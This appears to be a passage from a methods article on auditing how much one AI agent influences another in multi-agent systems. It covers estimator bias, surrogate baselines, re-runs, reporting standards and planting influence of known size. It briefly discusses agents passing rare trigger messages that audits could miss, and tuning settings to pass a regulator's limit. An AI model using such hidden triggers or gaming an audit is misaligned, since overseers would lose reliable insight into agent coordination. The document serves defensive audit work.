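Riedl notes that short records bias information estimates upward. But this formula subtracts ten such estimates from an eleventh, so with plain counting and two bins its leading bias is $-9/(2N)$. With $N = 20$ transitions between rounds, the bias is −0.225 nats, which could hide real synergy.

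To address estimation error, he used only two bins, added half a count to every combination so that none was empty, and repeated the analysis with the Miller–Madow correction. He also compared each group with 200 shuffled copies of its record and subtracted the copies' median estimate. As another baseline, he simulated simple agents that search by repeatedly halving the range and ignore one another.

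By the measure above, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values from all 600 groups, the combined p-value was below $10^{-16}$. A combined test can detect a weak tendency that many groups share. It can also detect a small flaw in the surrogates, because the same flaw in 600 groups adds up just as a real effect does. In either case, the combined test doesn't identify any particular group as synergistic.

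Another measure, based on pairs of agents, was significant in 32% of groups. But when Riedl repeated that analysis with three bins, the conclusion about the prompts depended on the baseline. After he removed straight-line trends over time, groups with plain instructions or personalities showed synergy, and groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). After he removed the behaviour of the simulated searchers instead, only the groups told to think about others showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter. An auditor who tried only one baseline would not have known that the other gave the opposite result.

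It is also unclear how the surrogates were made. The main text describes shifting agents' records in time so that they no longer line up. The appendix describes shuffling two-round blocks for all agents together, which keeps the records lined up but breaks the sequence of rounds. A group can look significant against shuffled surrogates simply because each agent's behaviour persists for more than two rounds.

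*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's study as a way to test whether a multi-agent system is more than the sum of its parts. A more direct way to audit influence would be to change one agent's guess, recompute the feedback and see how the other agents respond.

### What better access adds

An auditor who has only logs can show that A's past helps predict B's next action but can't rule out an unrecorded common cause. A low upper limit on A's influence is also weak evidence about situations the logs don't contain.

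If the log includes the probabilities that B gave to each action, an auditor doesn't have to estimate them from B's choices. Suppose B copies A 60% of the time. The log would show that B's probability of going left was 0.6 after A went left and 0.4 after A went right. If the two situations were otherwise the same, she could calculate the influence exactly from those two steps, as 0.020 nats. From actions alone, she would need about 240 steps for an 80% chance of detecting any influence. But even with logged probabilities, she can't rule out that something else influenced both A and B unless she can change A's message and see how B's probabilities respond.

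If the auditor may re-run the whole system, she can measure later effects too. If she picks each message at random and the reset restores everything relevant, a common cause can't explain a difference between the results. Random choice also makes the significance test simple, because she can shuffle the labels showing which run received which message.

Re-runs may never include a rare trigger if the alternative messages are drawn from A's own policy. If A sends the trigger 1% of the time, the auditor needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. She should therefore also insert suspicious messages by hand.

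The number of continuations matters as well. Chen and colleagues explain why two sets of re-runs ranked the opening messages consistently in a two-agent team but not in a ten-agent chain. In the small team, the variance of the messages' true values was 0.077, and the sampling variance of an average over four continuations was 0.023. In the long chain, the figures were 0.003 and 0.049. The long chain would therefore need roughly 110 continuations in each half of the data, instead of two, to match the small team's consistency. They measured reward, not influence, but an auditor can use the same split-half comparison to check whether her influence estimates are repeatable.

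The auditor should also check her estimates against runs that were not used to produce them. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that testing a method against its own estimates shows only that the method is self-consistent.

### What a report should state

An estimate of 0.03 nats from 10,000 steps, with one step of memory, is clear evidence of influence if each agent has two actions, but if each has nine, bias alone would produce an estimate of about that size. A reader needs the following details to interpret an estimate.

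| What to state | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| The quantity, with its formula and unit | Reading shared information, synergy or an effect on reward as influence, or confusing bits with nats |
| The access: logs, probabilities or re-runs | Treating an association in a log as an effect of A's action |
| The number of independent episodes, as well as steps | Counting one long streak, or one setting that lasts all episode, as many pieces of evidence |
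| The history length and delay for each agent | Crediting A with what B's own past explains, or missing a response to something earlier |
| The estimator's settings, including those tried and dropped | Choosing the settings that give the preferred answer |
| How the surrogates were made, and their results | Mistaking bias for influence, or testing for the wrong kind of dependence |
| A confidence interval | Reading "not significant" as "no influence", or "significant" as "strong" |
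| How often the method finds a planted influence of known size | Trusting a method that could not have found anything |

The auditor should fix the limit and the settings, such as history length, before looking at the results. Otherwise, she could try different history lengths until one gives an estimate low enough to pass. Someone trying to prove influence could search for a high estimate in the same way.

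The interval also has to reflect the number of independent episodes. To do this, the auditor can draw whole episodes from the record at random, with replacement, and estimate the influence again in each new sample. Because these samples repeat some episodes and leave out others, they add further upward bias. This bias makes an upper limit more cautious but can make a lower limit too high, so the auditor should correct for it before claiming that A has at least a certain influence.

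An audit can't conclude from a lower bound that influence is small, and it would pass every system if its estimator's maximum possible value were below the regulator's limit.

### Planting an influence of known size

An auditor can test the whole procedure, including the parts that no formula covers, by planting an influence of known size. She starts with a record in which A can't have influenced B, such as one that pairs A's actions from one episode with B's from another. She then replaces a random 20% of B's actions with the action A took one step earlier. If B otherwise goes left or right with equal probability, regardless of its past, it now matches A's previous action 60% of the time, and the planted influence is 0.020 nats. She repeats this with many records and analyses each one exactly as she analysed the real one.

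The test from the beginning of this section detects the planted influence only 42% of the time with 100 steps, but almost always with 1,000. A regulator would therefore not accept a non-significant result from 100 steps as evidence that A was within the limit.

Planting can also provide an upper limit for estimators whose distribution is unknown, such as neural ones. The auditor raises the planted influence until 95% of the planted records give a higher estimate than the real record. In the 100-step example, where the real estimate was 0.015 nats, this happens at about 0.050 nats, which agrees with the formula. She can also use planting to check an existing method for calculating upper limits. If she plants exactly 0.020 nats and the method gives a limit below 0.020 in more than 5% of records, its limits are too low.

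None of the three studies reports planting an influence of known size in its own data. Berg and colleagues planted groups, which tests whether their method finds the right members but not whether it estimates the amount of information correctly. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they calculated rankings for effects of known strength. Riedl's simulated searchers ignore one another, so they are a useful negative control, but they can't show how much synergy his tests would miss.

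Detecting a planted influence shows only that the method can find influence of that kind. An estimator that detects copying after one step may miss a response that comes five steps later, depends on a pattern of moves, or has a rare trigger. The auditor should plant each kind of influence that she wants to rule out, preferably by adding a rule to B in a running copy of the system, because editing a log leaves out how A would have reacted to B's new actions. Someone else should choose which records contain planted influence, without telling her, so that she can't keep adjusting the settings until the method finds it.
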